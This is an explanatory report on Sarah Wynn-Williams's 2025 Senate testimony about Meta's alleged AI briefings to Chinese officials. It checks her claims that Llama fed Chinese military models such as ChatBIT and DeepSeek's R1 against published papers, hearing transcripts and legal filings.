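# Sarah Wynn-Williams's 2025 Senate testimony on Meta and Chinese AI

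## The hearing of 9 April 2025 and the witness

On 9 April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams testified under oath to a United States Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China. She had been a director of global public policy at the company when it was called Facebook. Most of her testimony concerned censorship and user data, but she also made several claims about artificial intelligence. She said that the company began briefing Chinese officials on AI in 2015, and that its Llama models had helped Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. Meta called the testimony false.

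The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, held the hearing. Its title was "A Time for Truth", and its stated subject was Meta's foreign relations and what the company had told Congress about them. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the full committee, also attended, as did the Democrats Dick Durbin, Richard Blumenthal and Amy Klobuchar. All five backed the witness in their opening remarks, according to the record published by Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. Hawley then swore her in. Her oath is slight evidence that she was sincere, since a witness who knowingly lies to Congress risks prosecution, but she could still have been wrong about events she did not see.

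Of the five, only Grassley brought up the AI briefings in his opening remarks. He said Wynn-Williams had told his office that Facebook briefed the Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army on AI software, knowing that this would help the Chinese government's AI programme. Her written statement names only the Party as the audience for the briefings.

### What she alleged about AI

The written statement runs to four pages, and AI takes up only a few sentences of them. (The Senate's file name for the document carries the year 2024, which is a mistake.) In it Wynn-Williams makes four claims that the rest of this account examines:

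- Meta briefed the Chinese Communist Party "as early as 2015" on "critical emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence".
- The "explicit goal" of the briefings was "to help China outcompete American companies".
- Llama "has contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek".
- There is "a straight line you can draw from these briefings" to reports that China is developing military AI models "relying on Meta's Llama model".

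These claims need different kinds of evidence. An employee might have known whether a briefing took place, since that is a matter of meetings and documents. Its "explicit goal" depends on what executives wrote or said to one another. How much DeepSeek drew on Llama is a technical question that someone who had never worked at Meta could study from published papers. The "straight line" is a claim about cause and effect across most of a decade, and it is true only if the events at both ends happened and the first led to the second.

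She did quote one internal document in this part of the statement, describing a sales pitch to Beijing in which Facebook would help China "increase global influence and promote the China Dream". Her firmest assertion of proof, "I have the documents", comes a page earlier, after her claims about censorship tools and user data. She gave no such assurance for the sentence on Llama and DeepSeek.

### Weights, open-weight models and Llama

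To understand two of the four claims, the reader needs some idea of what Meta released. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. It turns the words into numbers, then multiplies and adds them, layer after layer, using a huge store of other numbers, called model weights, that stay fixed while the model runs. The weights start out more or less random. During training, software adjusts them slightly after each batch of predictions to make the next predictions a little better. Repeating this over a very large body of text produces a model that can write, translate or answer questions.

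The finished weights are computer files, and anyone can copy them like any other files. They hold most of the model's value because they are the result of its expensive training. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines without paying to train it again. They can also alter it by training it a little further on material they choose, such as medical records or military manuals.

Many companies keep their models' weights private. Customers send questions to the company's servers and get answers back, and the company can monitor what they do and cut them off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it has no practical way to take back a copy or see what someone does with it on a private computer. People at the hearing often called such models "open source", a loose term because a developer can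 publish a model's weights while keeping private the data and much of the method used to produce them.

Meta first released Llama, its family of open-weight language models, in February 2023. Because the weights are public, a laboratory in China can use Llama without contacting anyone at Meta. A Chinese group's use of Llama is therefore evidence about the effects of publishing weights, but it does not by itself show that Meta's staff helped the group or that earlier meetings with officials were connected to that use.

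### What she was in a position to see

Wynn-Williams (2026) gives the fullest account of her dates of employment in *Complaint*, the filing that opened her later lawsuit against Meta. She started at Facebook on 5 July 2011 as a manager of global public policy. In January 2017 Joel Kaplan, the company's head of policy and her direct superior, had her take over China policy temporarily. Facebook dismissed her on 24 August 2017.

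Set against those dates, the AI claims fall on either side of her departure:

| Date | Event | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Alleged start of the briefings | Employed in global policy, not yet overseeing China policy |
| January 2017 | She takes over China policy | Direct responsibility, for under eight months |
| 24 August 2017 | Facebook dismisses her | Leaves the company |
| February 2023 | Meta first releases Llama | Gone for about five and a half years |
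| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 draws worldwide attention | Gone for more than seven years |

She could, then, have first-hand knowledge of the briefings, though the case is weaker for 2015 than for 2017. A policy manager may well hear about a colleague's meetings with officials or read the papers prepared for them. But the complaint says she saw Facebook's China effort "firsthand" in the role she took on in 2017, two years after the briefings allegedly began. Her authority was also shrinking by then. She says that Kaplan and his team sidelined her through 2017, took the Latin American policy staff away from her and blocked her from hiring, including for a head of policy for Greater China, a post the company never approved. She may still have seen the relevant documents, but her account of the briefings has to rest more on those documents than on her job title.

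Wynn-Williams has no inside knowledge of Llama or DeepSeek from her time at Facebook, because neither existed yet. She knows about them as an outsider who follows the field. After Facebook she continued to work on technology policy, and in 2022 she was chief executive of Frontier Technology, an initiative of the Australian non-profit Minderoo Foundation that dealt with the social effects of AI. That is a respectable background for an opinion about Chinese AI, but it gives her no special access to how DeepSeek built its models. Her claim about them should be judged on the technical evidence, like anyone else's.

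In her written statement, Wynn-Williams says she served as director of global public policy for "nearly seven years starting in 2011" and refers to what she saw "throughout those seven years". The dates in her complaint give six years and about seven weeks, and she describes her time at the company there as six years. The figure of seven may come from counting the calendar years 2011 to 2017 inclusive. The discrepancy does not affect the AI claims much, since even a full seven years would have ended in 2018, long before Llama.

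More tellingly, the complaint's own passage on China does not mention AI briefings or any other AI claim. In it, she accuses Facebook of offering Beijing access to user data, going along with censorship, and blocking the account of Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire critical of the Party. She also describes a 78-page report that she filed in April 2024 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. Her examples of misconduct in China from that report are again user data, removed accounts and false testimony to Congress. A lawsuit about a gag order need not repeat every allegation, so the omission proves little, but it fits the impression that the AI claims were never central to her case.

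### The order against her

When she testified, Wynn-Williams was under an order not to criticise Meta. The order stems from a severance agreement she signed on 7 September 2017, two weeks after her dismissal. In it she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its officers or its products, and to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. She now says she signed under duress, because her family's health cover and the repayment of more than $300,000 in business expenses depended on it. Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout and agreed to arbitrate in return, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

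Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in the United States on 11 March 2025. Meta had filed for emergency relief four days earlier, and an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, heard the request on the day of publication without her. She says that Meta sent notice to a defunct email address; Meta has accused her of hiding the book project from it. On 12 March Gowen issued what the parties call the interim award. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the copy that Meta published, reported his finding that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without relief. He had no power over the publisher, which had not signed an arbitration agreement, so the book stayed on sale. But he barred Wynn-Williams from promoting it and from making critical comments about Meta, and told her to retract earlier ones where she could.

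The most important part of the award for weighing her testimony is that the ban applies "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". Gowen was deciding whether Meta would probably win a contract claim, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that he thought it would. An accurate criticism can breach a promise not to disparage as much as an invented one can. According to her complaint, he made no findings about the book's content.

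Meta nevertheless presented the award as a judgment on the book's truth. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that the ruling "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published", and the company sent the same statement to Fortune (2025). The publisher correctly replied that the order makes no reference to the book's claims.

Her supporters also read too much into the order, but in her favour. Hawley said Facebook was desperate to stop her because she "knows the truth about Facebook". Wynn-Williams told the senators that her disclosures were important in a way "directly proportional to the ferocity" of Meta's efforts against her. In the complaint she adds that Meta never sued for defamation because truth would be a complete defence. That may be so, but a company with a signed promise of silence has a simpler claim in contract, whether or not the book is accurate, because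 it does not have to prove anything false. The fight over the book is not evidence either way about what happened in Beijing in 2015, let alone about how DeepSeek trained its models.

The order affects how much evidence there is. On 31 March 2025 Gowen refused to lift it and suggested, in words quoted in the complaint, that Wynn-Williams could not hold "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe". Nine days later she testified anyway, at the subcommittee's invitation. "This may be the last time that I'm allowed to speak," she said towards the end. Since then she has had little freedom to explain or correct the AI claims in public, or to answer critics. Apart from the hearing, the main source for those claims is the written answers she later sent to Senator Cory Booker.

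Hawley told the hearing that Meta was threatening Wynn-Williams with $50,000 in punitive damages every time she mentioned Facebook in public. According to the complaint, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, as damages fixed in advance, plus compensatory and punitive damages. Meta is demanding this money in the arbitration, and no one has ordered her to pay it. In March 2026 Meta also asked the arbitrator now handling the main case to sanction her $1,500 for each alleged breach of the interim award, citing public events in Britain at which, she says, she never mentioned Meta or the book.

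On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams asked the federal court for Northern California to halt the arbitration and throw out the interim award. She also sought a preliminary injunction to lift the order at once, according to her law firm's announcement, Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). Meta answered that she was "trying to use the legal process to sell books", in a statement quoted in Ortutay's *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (2026). It called the book "divorced from reality" and said an arbitrator had already ruled that the book broke her agreement. This overstated the ruling, which was an emergency finding that Meta was likely to succeed. The full arbitration hearing, at that point due in October 2026, was to decide whether the book broke the agreement.

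The two sides argued her request before a federal judge on 20 August 2026. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December, and *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) still described her as under the order on 4 December. On 26 November, she had given the Orwell Lecture at the Southbank Centre in London. She spoke about the power of companies with large legal departments, but according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, she had to avoid directly discussing the subject of her own book.

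## Whether Meta briefed Chinese officials on AI, and the claimed link to military use

China blocked Facebook in 2009, and the company spent much of the next decade trying to get back in. It called the effort Project Aldrin, after the astronaut Buzz Aldrin, and told only staff who needed to know. *Zuckerberg's Meta considered sharing user data with China, whistleblower alleges* (Muffett, 2025) reposts the fullest public account, a Washington Post article of 9 March 2025. The newspaper had seen Wynn-Williams's 78-page report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the accompanying internal papers. According to that report, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, formed a China team in 2014 to develop a version of Facebook that could operate there legally. By 2015 the company was negotiating terms with Chinese officials. It built a censorship system for them to review, agreed to hire at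 least 300 content moderators, and proposed that Hony Capital, a Chinese private-equity firm, decide which posts were lawful. The company had abandoned the effort by 2019.

This history makes the alleged briefings plausible. Facebook wanted permission from a government that distrusted its main product, so it had good reason to show off its engineering. It is less clear how much of what it showed was AI, or whether Chinese officials learned anything they could use.

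### What she said under questioning

Hawley asked whether Facebook's staff had ever briefed members of the Chinese Communist Party. "Regularly," Wynn-Williams said. In the transcript published by Lima-Strong, she describes meetings at every level, from Zuckerberg and his deputy Sheryl Sandberg down to ordinary engineers. She listed the topics as facial recognition, photo tagging, live video and the building of data centres.

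Hawley asked whether, to her knowledge, the briefings had included artificial intelligence, and she said yes. When he asked whether this had happened once or regularly, she replied that it was "a great area of investigation for your committee". She had given Grassley a similar answer when he asked what information and technology the company had provided, praising the talent of Meta's engineers and suggesting that the committee look into the extent of what was provided. Her "regularly" therefore applies to briefings in general, and she confirmed only that AI came up in them.

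Facial recognition is a kind of AI, and so is the software that suggests whom to tag in a photo. Her "yes" could be accurate whether engineers did little more than demonstrate how Facebook matched names to faces or taught officials how to build such a system, which would be far more serious. Her answers do not show which happened.

She also said that the Open Compute Project had five Chinese companies as members. Facebook started this project in 2011 to publish designs for servers and data centres that any company could use. Chinese firms may well have learned a good deal from it, but they did so openly and alongside American firms, so their membership is poor evidence of private briefings.

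Senator Blumenthal asked Wynn-Williams whether Facebook had shared facial recognition, AI models and other sensitive technology with Chinese security officials. She did not answer, and said instead that Zuckerberg's greatest trick had been "wrapping the American flag around himself" while building a business in China.

That exchange makes it harder to rely on Grassley's opening remark that, according to Wynn-Williams, Facebook had briefed the People's Liberation Army on AI. She did not repeat this in her statement, her testimony or her written answers. When Grassley asked which officials Meta's staff had met, she named Lu Wei, a senior propaganda official, and referred to leading figures in the Party, but mentioned no one from the military. She may have told Grassley's office more in private, but only his paraphrase is public.

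Her written answers are much firmer than her testimony. Senator Booker had asked whether American leadership would suffer if technology companies put profit before innovation; he did not ask about briefings. Wynn-Williams (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, replied that Meta had given the Party "detailed briefing, demos, and testing" on facial recognition, photo tagging and artificial intelligence. She added that the company had instructed skilled employees to provide what China needed to outcompete American firms. She also listed expertise in data-centre hardware, including servers with GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models. She gave no date, name or description of any particular AI briefing, and none of the ten footnotes in her answers supports this passage.

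The word "testing" may refer to Facebook's censorship tool. At the hearing she said that Party officials had tested the tool and asked for changes, including assurances that it could filter images. Her memoir, in a passage quoted by Liberty Nation, a conservative website, lists facial recognition and photo tagging among the "moderation tools" that Facebook would build for Chinese censorship. Some of the AI demonstrations may therefore have been of the censorship system. If so, officials would have seen what Facebook's image software could do, which is much less than learning how to make it.

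She also wrote of a "decade-long endeavor" to share expertise with the Party. She could vouch for only part of that decade because Facebook dismissed her in August 2017. According to the Post, the company had abandoned its China plans by 2019.

### What the documents cover

Hawley displayed several internal documents and said the committee had the names of the employees in them. They are the best evidence in the case, but they support other allegations. Set beside the AI claims, the support looks like this:

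| Claim | Support offered |
|---|---|
| A Chinese official pressed Facebook to act against the dissident Guo Wengui | Meeting notes, shown at the hearing |
| Facebook would give Beijing access to Chinese users' data | Internal email, shown at the hearing |
| Engineers discussed blocking web traffic on China's behalf | Internal chat, shown at the hearing |
| Facebook offered to reduce China's reliance on Cisco and IBM | "Value proposition" papers, which she offered to supply |
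| Staff held many meetings with senior Party officials | Further documents, which she offered to supply |
| Staff briefed officials on AI | Her word |
| Staff briefed the Chinese military on AI | Grassley's account of what she told his office |

Wynn-Williams told Grassley that Facebook said in its "value proposition" papers that China would not have to rely on Cisco or IBM if it had Facebook's technical help. She offered twice to provide the documentation. Domino Theory reports that she came across the documents setting out Facebook's offer to China when she ran the China team in 2017.

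Even if the papers match what she told Grassley, they would not quite prove that the "explicit goal" of the briefings was to help China outcompete American companies. The offer to make China less dependent on Cisco and IBM was part of a pitch to get Facebook into the Chinese market. In her written statement, Wynn-Williams says that executives acted "to win favor with Beijing" and build a business. On that account, helping China compete was a way to get Facebook into the market, not the aim itself. Cisco and IBM could still have lost sales of equipment and services in China as a result, and an American senator may reasonably object to the offer.

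No document recording an AI briefing seems to have been published. The Post's article on the SEC report describes censorship tools, user data, covertly launched apps and the Guo affair, but not a briefing on AI. Its closest reference is a quotation in which Wynn-Williams accused Meta of "briefing them on the latest technological developments". The article also discusses DeepSeek and Meta's talk of beating China in AI, so a document about AI briefings would have been relevant. Her later lawsuit also omits AI from its list of the SEC report's subjects.

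Wynn-Williams was already making this claim around the time her book came out, about a month before the hearing, so these omissions do not mean that she made it up for the Senate. ChannelNews' *Did Meta Help China Develop Censorship Tools?* reports her as saying that Facebook's efforts to win over the Party extended to "providing briefings to CCP officials on new technologies like artificial intelligence". This earlier statement is not new evidence for the claim, because it also comes from her.

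The papers themselves are worth seeing because speakers at the hearing did not always describe the record carefully. Hawley accused Facebook's general counsel of lying to the Senate in 2017 by denying Chinese pressure over Guo's account. But Meta's *Sarah Wynn-Williams’ New Book Of Old News* (2025) quotes more of that testimony, in which the lawyer acknowledged receiving a report about the account from representatives of the Chinese government. The meeting notes suggest more pressure than the lawyer admitted to, so the criticism may still be fair, but Hawley left out an important part of the answer. A short description of an unpublished "value proposition" could leave out just as much.

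### Meta's denial and the $18 billion

Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels responded on the day of the hearing. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* printed his statement, which called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". He said that Zuckerberg had been "public about our interest in offering our services in China" and that the press had widely reported the details for more than a decade. The statement ended with "we do not operate our services in China today."

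The opening words of Meta's statement reject the whole testimony, including the claim about AI briefings. The rest of the statement does not address the briefings. Facebook could have briefed officials in 2015 and still operate no services in China ten years later. The long-running press coverage of the company's interest in China is also irrelevant unless it covered the briefings.

Meta's longer rebuttal of the book also doesn't address AI briefings. Its four pages answer claims about the company's China ambitions, a secretly tested app, the censorship tool and Guo, mostly by pointing to old news coverage. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Post that the company "ultimately opted not to go through with the ideas we'd explored". That exploration could easily have included briefings. These responses don't amount to an admission, since companies facing many accusations often answer only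 some of them. But Meta has not publicly given a specific denial that could be checked against her account.

Hawley told the hearing that Meta had said the night before that it did no business in China. Wynn-Williams replied that the company had "a $18.3 billion business in China", and in her written statement she cited Meta's SEC filings for the claim that China is its second-biggest market.

The figure of $18 billion in revenue from China is real. Meta's annual report assigns revenue to countries by the customer's address, and its customers are the advertisers. Most people in China cannot use Facebook or Instagram, but Chinese companies pay Meta to show advertisements to people in other countries. Fortune (2021) described the same trade when analysts put it at $5 billion a year.

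Meta says it does not operate its "services" in China, which is a narrower claim than saying it does no business there. Wynn-Williams treats this as a lie and cites advertising revenue, which does not contradict it. Her other example, the 2014 launch in China of Oculus, Facebook's virtual-reality business, is stronger because it involved a product for the Chinese market.

Her statement also presents the $18 billion business as the result of executives secretly courting Beijing. Ortutay's *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China* (2025) put that link in its headline. But the Post's article says that Chinese sellers were already buying ads through resellers a decade ago to reach customers abroad, while Facebook was still seeking permission to operate in China. The trade did not depend on Project Aldrin succeeding, and it grew after the project failed.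 That much Chinese revenue gives Meta a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, but it is not evidence that AI briefings took place or that they earned the company anything.

### ChatBIT, the military model

There is better evidence for the military-use end of her "straight line". She told the Senate of "recent revelations" that China was developing military AI with Llama, apparently meaning a Reuters story of 1 November 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported on a Chinese academic paper about a model called ChatBIT.

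The paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), appeared in a Chinese defence-technology journal. Three of its six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University of China, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The team wanted a model that could answer questions about military intelligence from open sources, meaning material anyone can collect without spying. Existing models made up too many facts to be reliable for this.

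The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, a Llama model with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 records of dialogue collected online. Reuters called the base model "Llama 2 13B" but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. The paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B, which fits that date. The base model was therefore more than a year old when the paper appeared.

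The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics had also made from Llama. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which score a model's answer by how closely its words and phrases match those in a reference answer. ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points. The scores usually run from 0 to 100, so these gains are modest for a model trained specially on military questions. The scores also measure similarity of wording, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer is true.

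Reuters reported that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) traces that figure to an estimate of Vicuna's general ability. A model can beat Vicuna on military questions without coming close to GPT-4 at anything else. ChatBIT's researchers did not tell Reuters whether anyone had put it into service, though their paper mentioned later uses in strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

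In Meta's first response, Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta's terms forbid military uses, warfare and espionage, but that does not show Meta could enforce them.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, questioned whether the work had achieved much. She called 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, used to train most large models. But she was comparing fine-tuning data with pre-training data, and fine-tuning often works with a small set because the model can already read and write. The small number does suggest that the Chinese researchers added little of their own, which means that most of what ChatBIT could do came from Meta's work.

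Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence group, also used Llama 2 to help plan the jamming of enemy radar, according to Cheung. In their simulation, Llama 2 raised the score for the jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at Norinco, another state arms company, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in military exercises. Wynn-Williams told Grassley that Chinese researchers had used Llama for "AI weapons". The radar work comes closest to that description, but it was a simulation, and ChatBIT answered questions. Her more careful claim, that China was developing models for military use, is well supported.

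### Whether a straight line connects them

The claimed link holds only if the briefings contributed something to this later work. They cannot have included Llama itself, because Meta did not release it until 2023. Hawley obscured this at the hearing when he described Facebook as briefing Chinese officials "on this model". Wynn-Williams had not said that, but she did not correct him.

The briefings may have passed on more general knowledge. The topics Wynn-Williams named were mostly images, video and data centres, while ChatBIT works with text. Llama and nearly all other large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers described in a public paper in 2017, two years after the alleged briefings began. Advice on data centres might have helped Chinese companies train their own large models, and this is the best argument that the briefings passed on useful knowledge.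 But it has little to do with ChatBIT, whose makers avoided the expensive part of training by starting from Llama.

They needed a copy of the weights, some dialogue data, modest computing power and a known method of fine-tuning. Cheung, citing the ChatBIT paper, describes one such method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction made by multiplying two much thinner matrices, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. Only *B* and *A* need training, which a university laboratory has enough computing power to do. A matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns has about 26 million weights. If *B* is 8 columns wide and *A* is 8 rows high, they contain 81,920 numbers between them, about 0.3 percent as many.

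The decision that mattered for ChatBIT was Meta's release of Llama's weights. Meta at first gave the original model's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but copies were circulating freely online by March 2023. The ChatBIT team could have done the same work if Facebook had never sent an engineer to China. Vicuna's American makers also fine-tuned the same Llama model on conversations, and no one suggests that they needed the 2015 briefing in Beijing. If Meta had kept the weights private, the ChatBIT team would have had to find another model.

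A weaker reading of the "straight line" is still possible. Wynn-Williams may have meant that the briefings and the release of Llama both reflected Meta's willingness to let valuable technology reach China when that suited its business. She hinted at something like this when she told Hawley that a strong Chinese rival could help Meta by letting it present Llama as the American open-source option that the United States needed. She offered no document to support this and described it only as something "you could say".

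In both decisions, Meta put its own growth ahead of keeping technology from China. In 2015, Facebook was allegedly offering the Chinese government help in return for access to its market. In 2023, after giving up on that market, the company released a model to researchers around the world under terms that prohibited military use. If the "value proposition" papers show that executives knowingly traded away an American advantage, they would strengthen Wynn-Williams's criticism of the company's character. But they would not show that the briefings helped cause ChatBIT, which is what drawing a line "from these briefings" to Chinese military models implies.

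## Whether DeepSeek was built on Llama

Wynn-Williams's claim about DeepSeek became stronger as she repeated it. In her written statement, she said that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek. At the hearing, Grassley asked whether Meta was currently giving the Chinese government access to AI technology. In the transcript published by Lima-Strong, she answered that Llama was "part of what powers DeepSeek". Hawley then asked whether Llama, and Facebook's sharing of information with officials, had helped lead to DeepSeek. She replied that it was "widely reported" that DeepSeek's model was "in part based on" Llama, but did not address the sharing of information. In her later written answers, she dropped "in part" and wrote that DeepSeek's model and Qwen 3, from China's Alibaba, "are built on Meta's Llama AI model" and "would not be possible without" it.

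At the hearing she pointed to press reports for this, and in the written answers she cited three articles. The phrase "built on" could mean at least four things:

- Architecture: DeepSeek copied the design of Llama's layers, which it could do from Meta's papers.
- Weights: DeepSeek started from Llama's trained weights and trained them further, as the makers of ChatBIT did.
- Outputs: DeepSeek trained its model on text that Llama had written, which is distillation.
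- Published know-how: DeepSeek learned from Meta's papers and software which methods work.

DeepSeek would have depended most on Llama if it had used the model's weights, because it would have skipped the most expensive stage of training. Nearly every AI laboratory learns from Meta's papers.

### DeepSeek's first language model

DeepSeek became a separate company in July 2023 and released its first general language models that November, the larger with 67 billion weights. The best evidence for Wynn-Williams's claim is the January 2024 paper on these models, in which DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the detailed design largely followed Llama's.

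Meta had put that design together mostly from other people's work. *LLaMA* (2023) starts from Google's 2017 transformer and cites a source for each change: Zhang and Sennrich for RMSNorm, Shazeer for SwiGLU, and Su and colleagues for rotary embeddings. RMSNorm divides a list of numbers by its root mean square, which keeps the values entering each layer in a sensible range. For example, the list (3, 4) becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13). SwiGLU computes two lists from the same input and uses one to scale the entries of the other. Rotary embeddings record word order by rotating pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on a word's position.

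DeepSeek's larger model also used grouped-query attention, which saves memory. Google researchers published it in May 2023, after the first Llama but before Llama 2, whose largest version used it.

| Part of the design | Public since | DeepSeek's first 67B model | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | Yes | Yes, in altered form |
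| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Yes | No, replaced by latent attention |
| All weights used for every token | 2017 | Yes | No, replaced by a mixture of experts |

A laboratory that copies an architecture still has to train the model. On its model card, DeepSeek says it trained the 67-billion-weight model "from scratch" on 2 trillion tokens. The published files are consistent with that, since the model has 95 layers, compared with 80 in the Llama 2 model nearest in size, and a vocabulary about three times as large.

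DeepSeek's download page tags the model "llama". A widely used software library uses this tag to select the code that runs the model. The tag reflects the design the model shares with Llama, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the weights came from Meta. *TinyLlama* (2024) likewise describes a small model that uses Llama's architecture but has its own separately trained weights.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

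DeepSeek made R1, the model that drew attention in January 2025, from V3, which it had released a month earlier. *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025) describes the two as "architecturally identical". By then DeepSeek had replaced two large parts of the design it had shared with Llama.

One difference was in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. For every earlier token, the model stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which quickly fill up memory. Llama 3 saves space with grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads (the units that carry out attention) share the same keys and values. DeepSeek instead introduced multi-head latent attention in its 2024 V2 model, according to *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024). The model compresses its internal numbers for a token, *h*, into a much shorter list, *c* = *W*<sub>down</sub>*h*,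 and stores that. When it needs the keys and values, it rebuilds them from *c* using two more matrices.

DeepSeek also changed how the model uses its weights. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model when V3 came out, applies all 405 billion weights to every token. V3 has 671 billion, but a router sends each token to 8 of 256 "experts", or blocks of weights. Only 37 billion weights are active for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). This approach did not come from Llama either. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it through Google's GShard of 2020 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral to DeepSeek's own research.

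R1 keeps some of the older design. It still applies RMSNorm before each main step and still uses SwiGLU, according to *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026). These parts could be cited to call R1 a descendant of Llama's architecture, but Meta had borrowed both.

DeepSeek could not simply have loaded Meta's weights into V3, because V3 has 61 layers and Llama 3.1 405B has 126, with matrices of different sizes. V3 also has a router and matrices for latent attention, which Llama lacks. Both companies published their weights, so outsiders can confirm these differences themselves. DeepSeek reports pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, close to the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1.

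Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, then explain how they trained V3's base model to reason. They first made a trial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training favours the attempts that earn a reward. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded correct answers and the requested format, and the researchers scored each answer against the rest of its group:

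*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without the need for worked solutions from Llama or any other model.

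R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the researchers began with a few thousand readable examples, which people and language models had produced by tidying up R1-Zero's reasoning. They followed this with more reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

Use of Llama's outputs is harder to rule out because DeepSeek has not published its training data. Guo and colleagues say they pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text. They acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. Willison reports in *deepseek v3* that when he first asked V3 what model it was, the output described it as "based on OpenAI's GPT-4 architecture". This is weak evidence, since a model may repeat such a description from its training text. Still, both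 clues suggest a link to OpenAI rather than Llama. American companies have also accused Chinese firms of distilling their closed models, but that allegation is separate from Wynn-Williams's.

### The Amazon post and the distilled Llama models

Wynn-Williams cites an Amazon post of 29 January 2025 as her source for the words "built on Meta's Llama AI model". The post is about running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models" on Amazon's cloud service. These models do contain Llama's weights, but they are separate from R1, and DeepSeek made them after training R1 to reason.

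The process had four steps:

1. DeepSeek used a partly trained version of R1 to write many solutions to problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic.
2. Its researchers kept the correct, readable solutions, about 600,000 in all, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation.
3. They took existing open-weight models, including two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.
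4. They fine-tuned those models on the examples, so that the smaller models learned to imitate R1's way of working through a problem.

R1 added reasoning to the Llama models' general ability to read and write. The skill therefore passed from DeepSeek's model to Meta's, whereas Wynn-Williams cited the post to show the opposite. According to Guo and colleagues, the distilled models outperformed the original versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions.

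Measured in tokens, Meta had already done most of the training for these smaller models. The researchers list 804,745 examples averaging about 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Meta had pre-trained the Llama models on about 15 trillion, so one pass through DeepSeek's examples adds roughly 0.03 percent. An addition that small is typical of building on existing weights, whereas V3's 14.8 trillion tokens are on the scale of a full pre-training run.

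Her sentence is true if "Deepseek's AI model" means one of these distilled Llama models. But she was writing about a model that threatened American leadership, which was R1. The distillation did not depend on Llama either. Four of the six distilled models DeepSeek released used Alibaba's Qwen. The largest of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 percent on AIME, slightly above the 70 percent of the Llama version with more than twice as many weights.

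### One tenth of the computing power

Wynn-Williams also wrote that the Chinese models use about "one tenth of the computing power" that Llama does, citing a January 2025 Wired article. For DeepSeek this is about right, whether she meant running the models or training them.

Mohanty puts the training of DeepSeek's V3 at just under 2.8 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. Meta reported 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, so DeepSeek's total is about 9 percent of Meta's. The two companies used similar Nvidia chips. Meta used the H100, and DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

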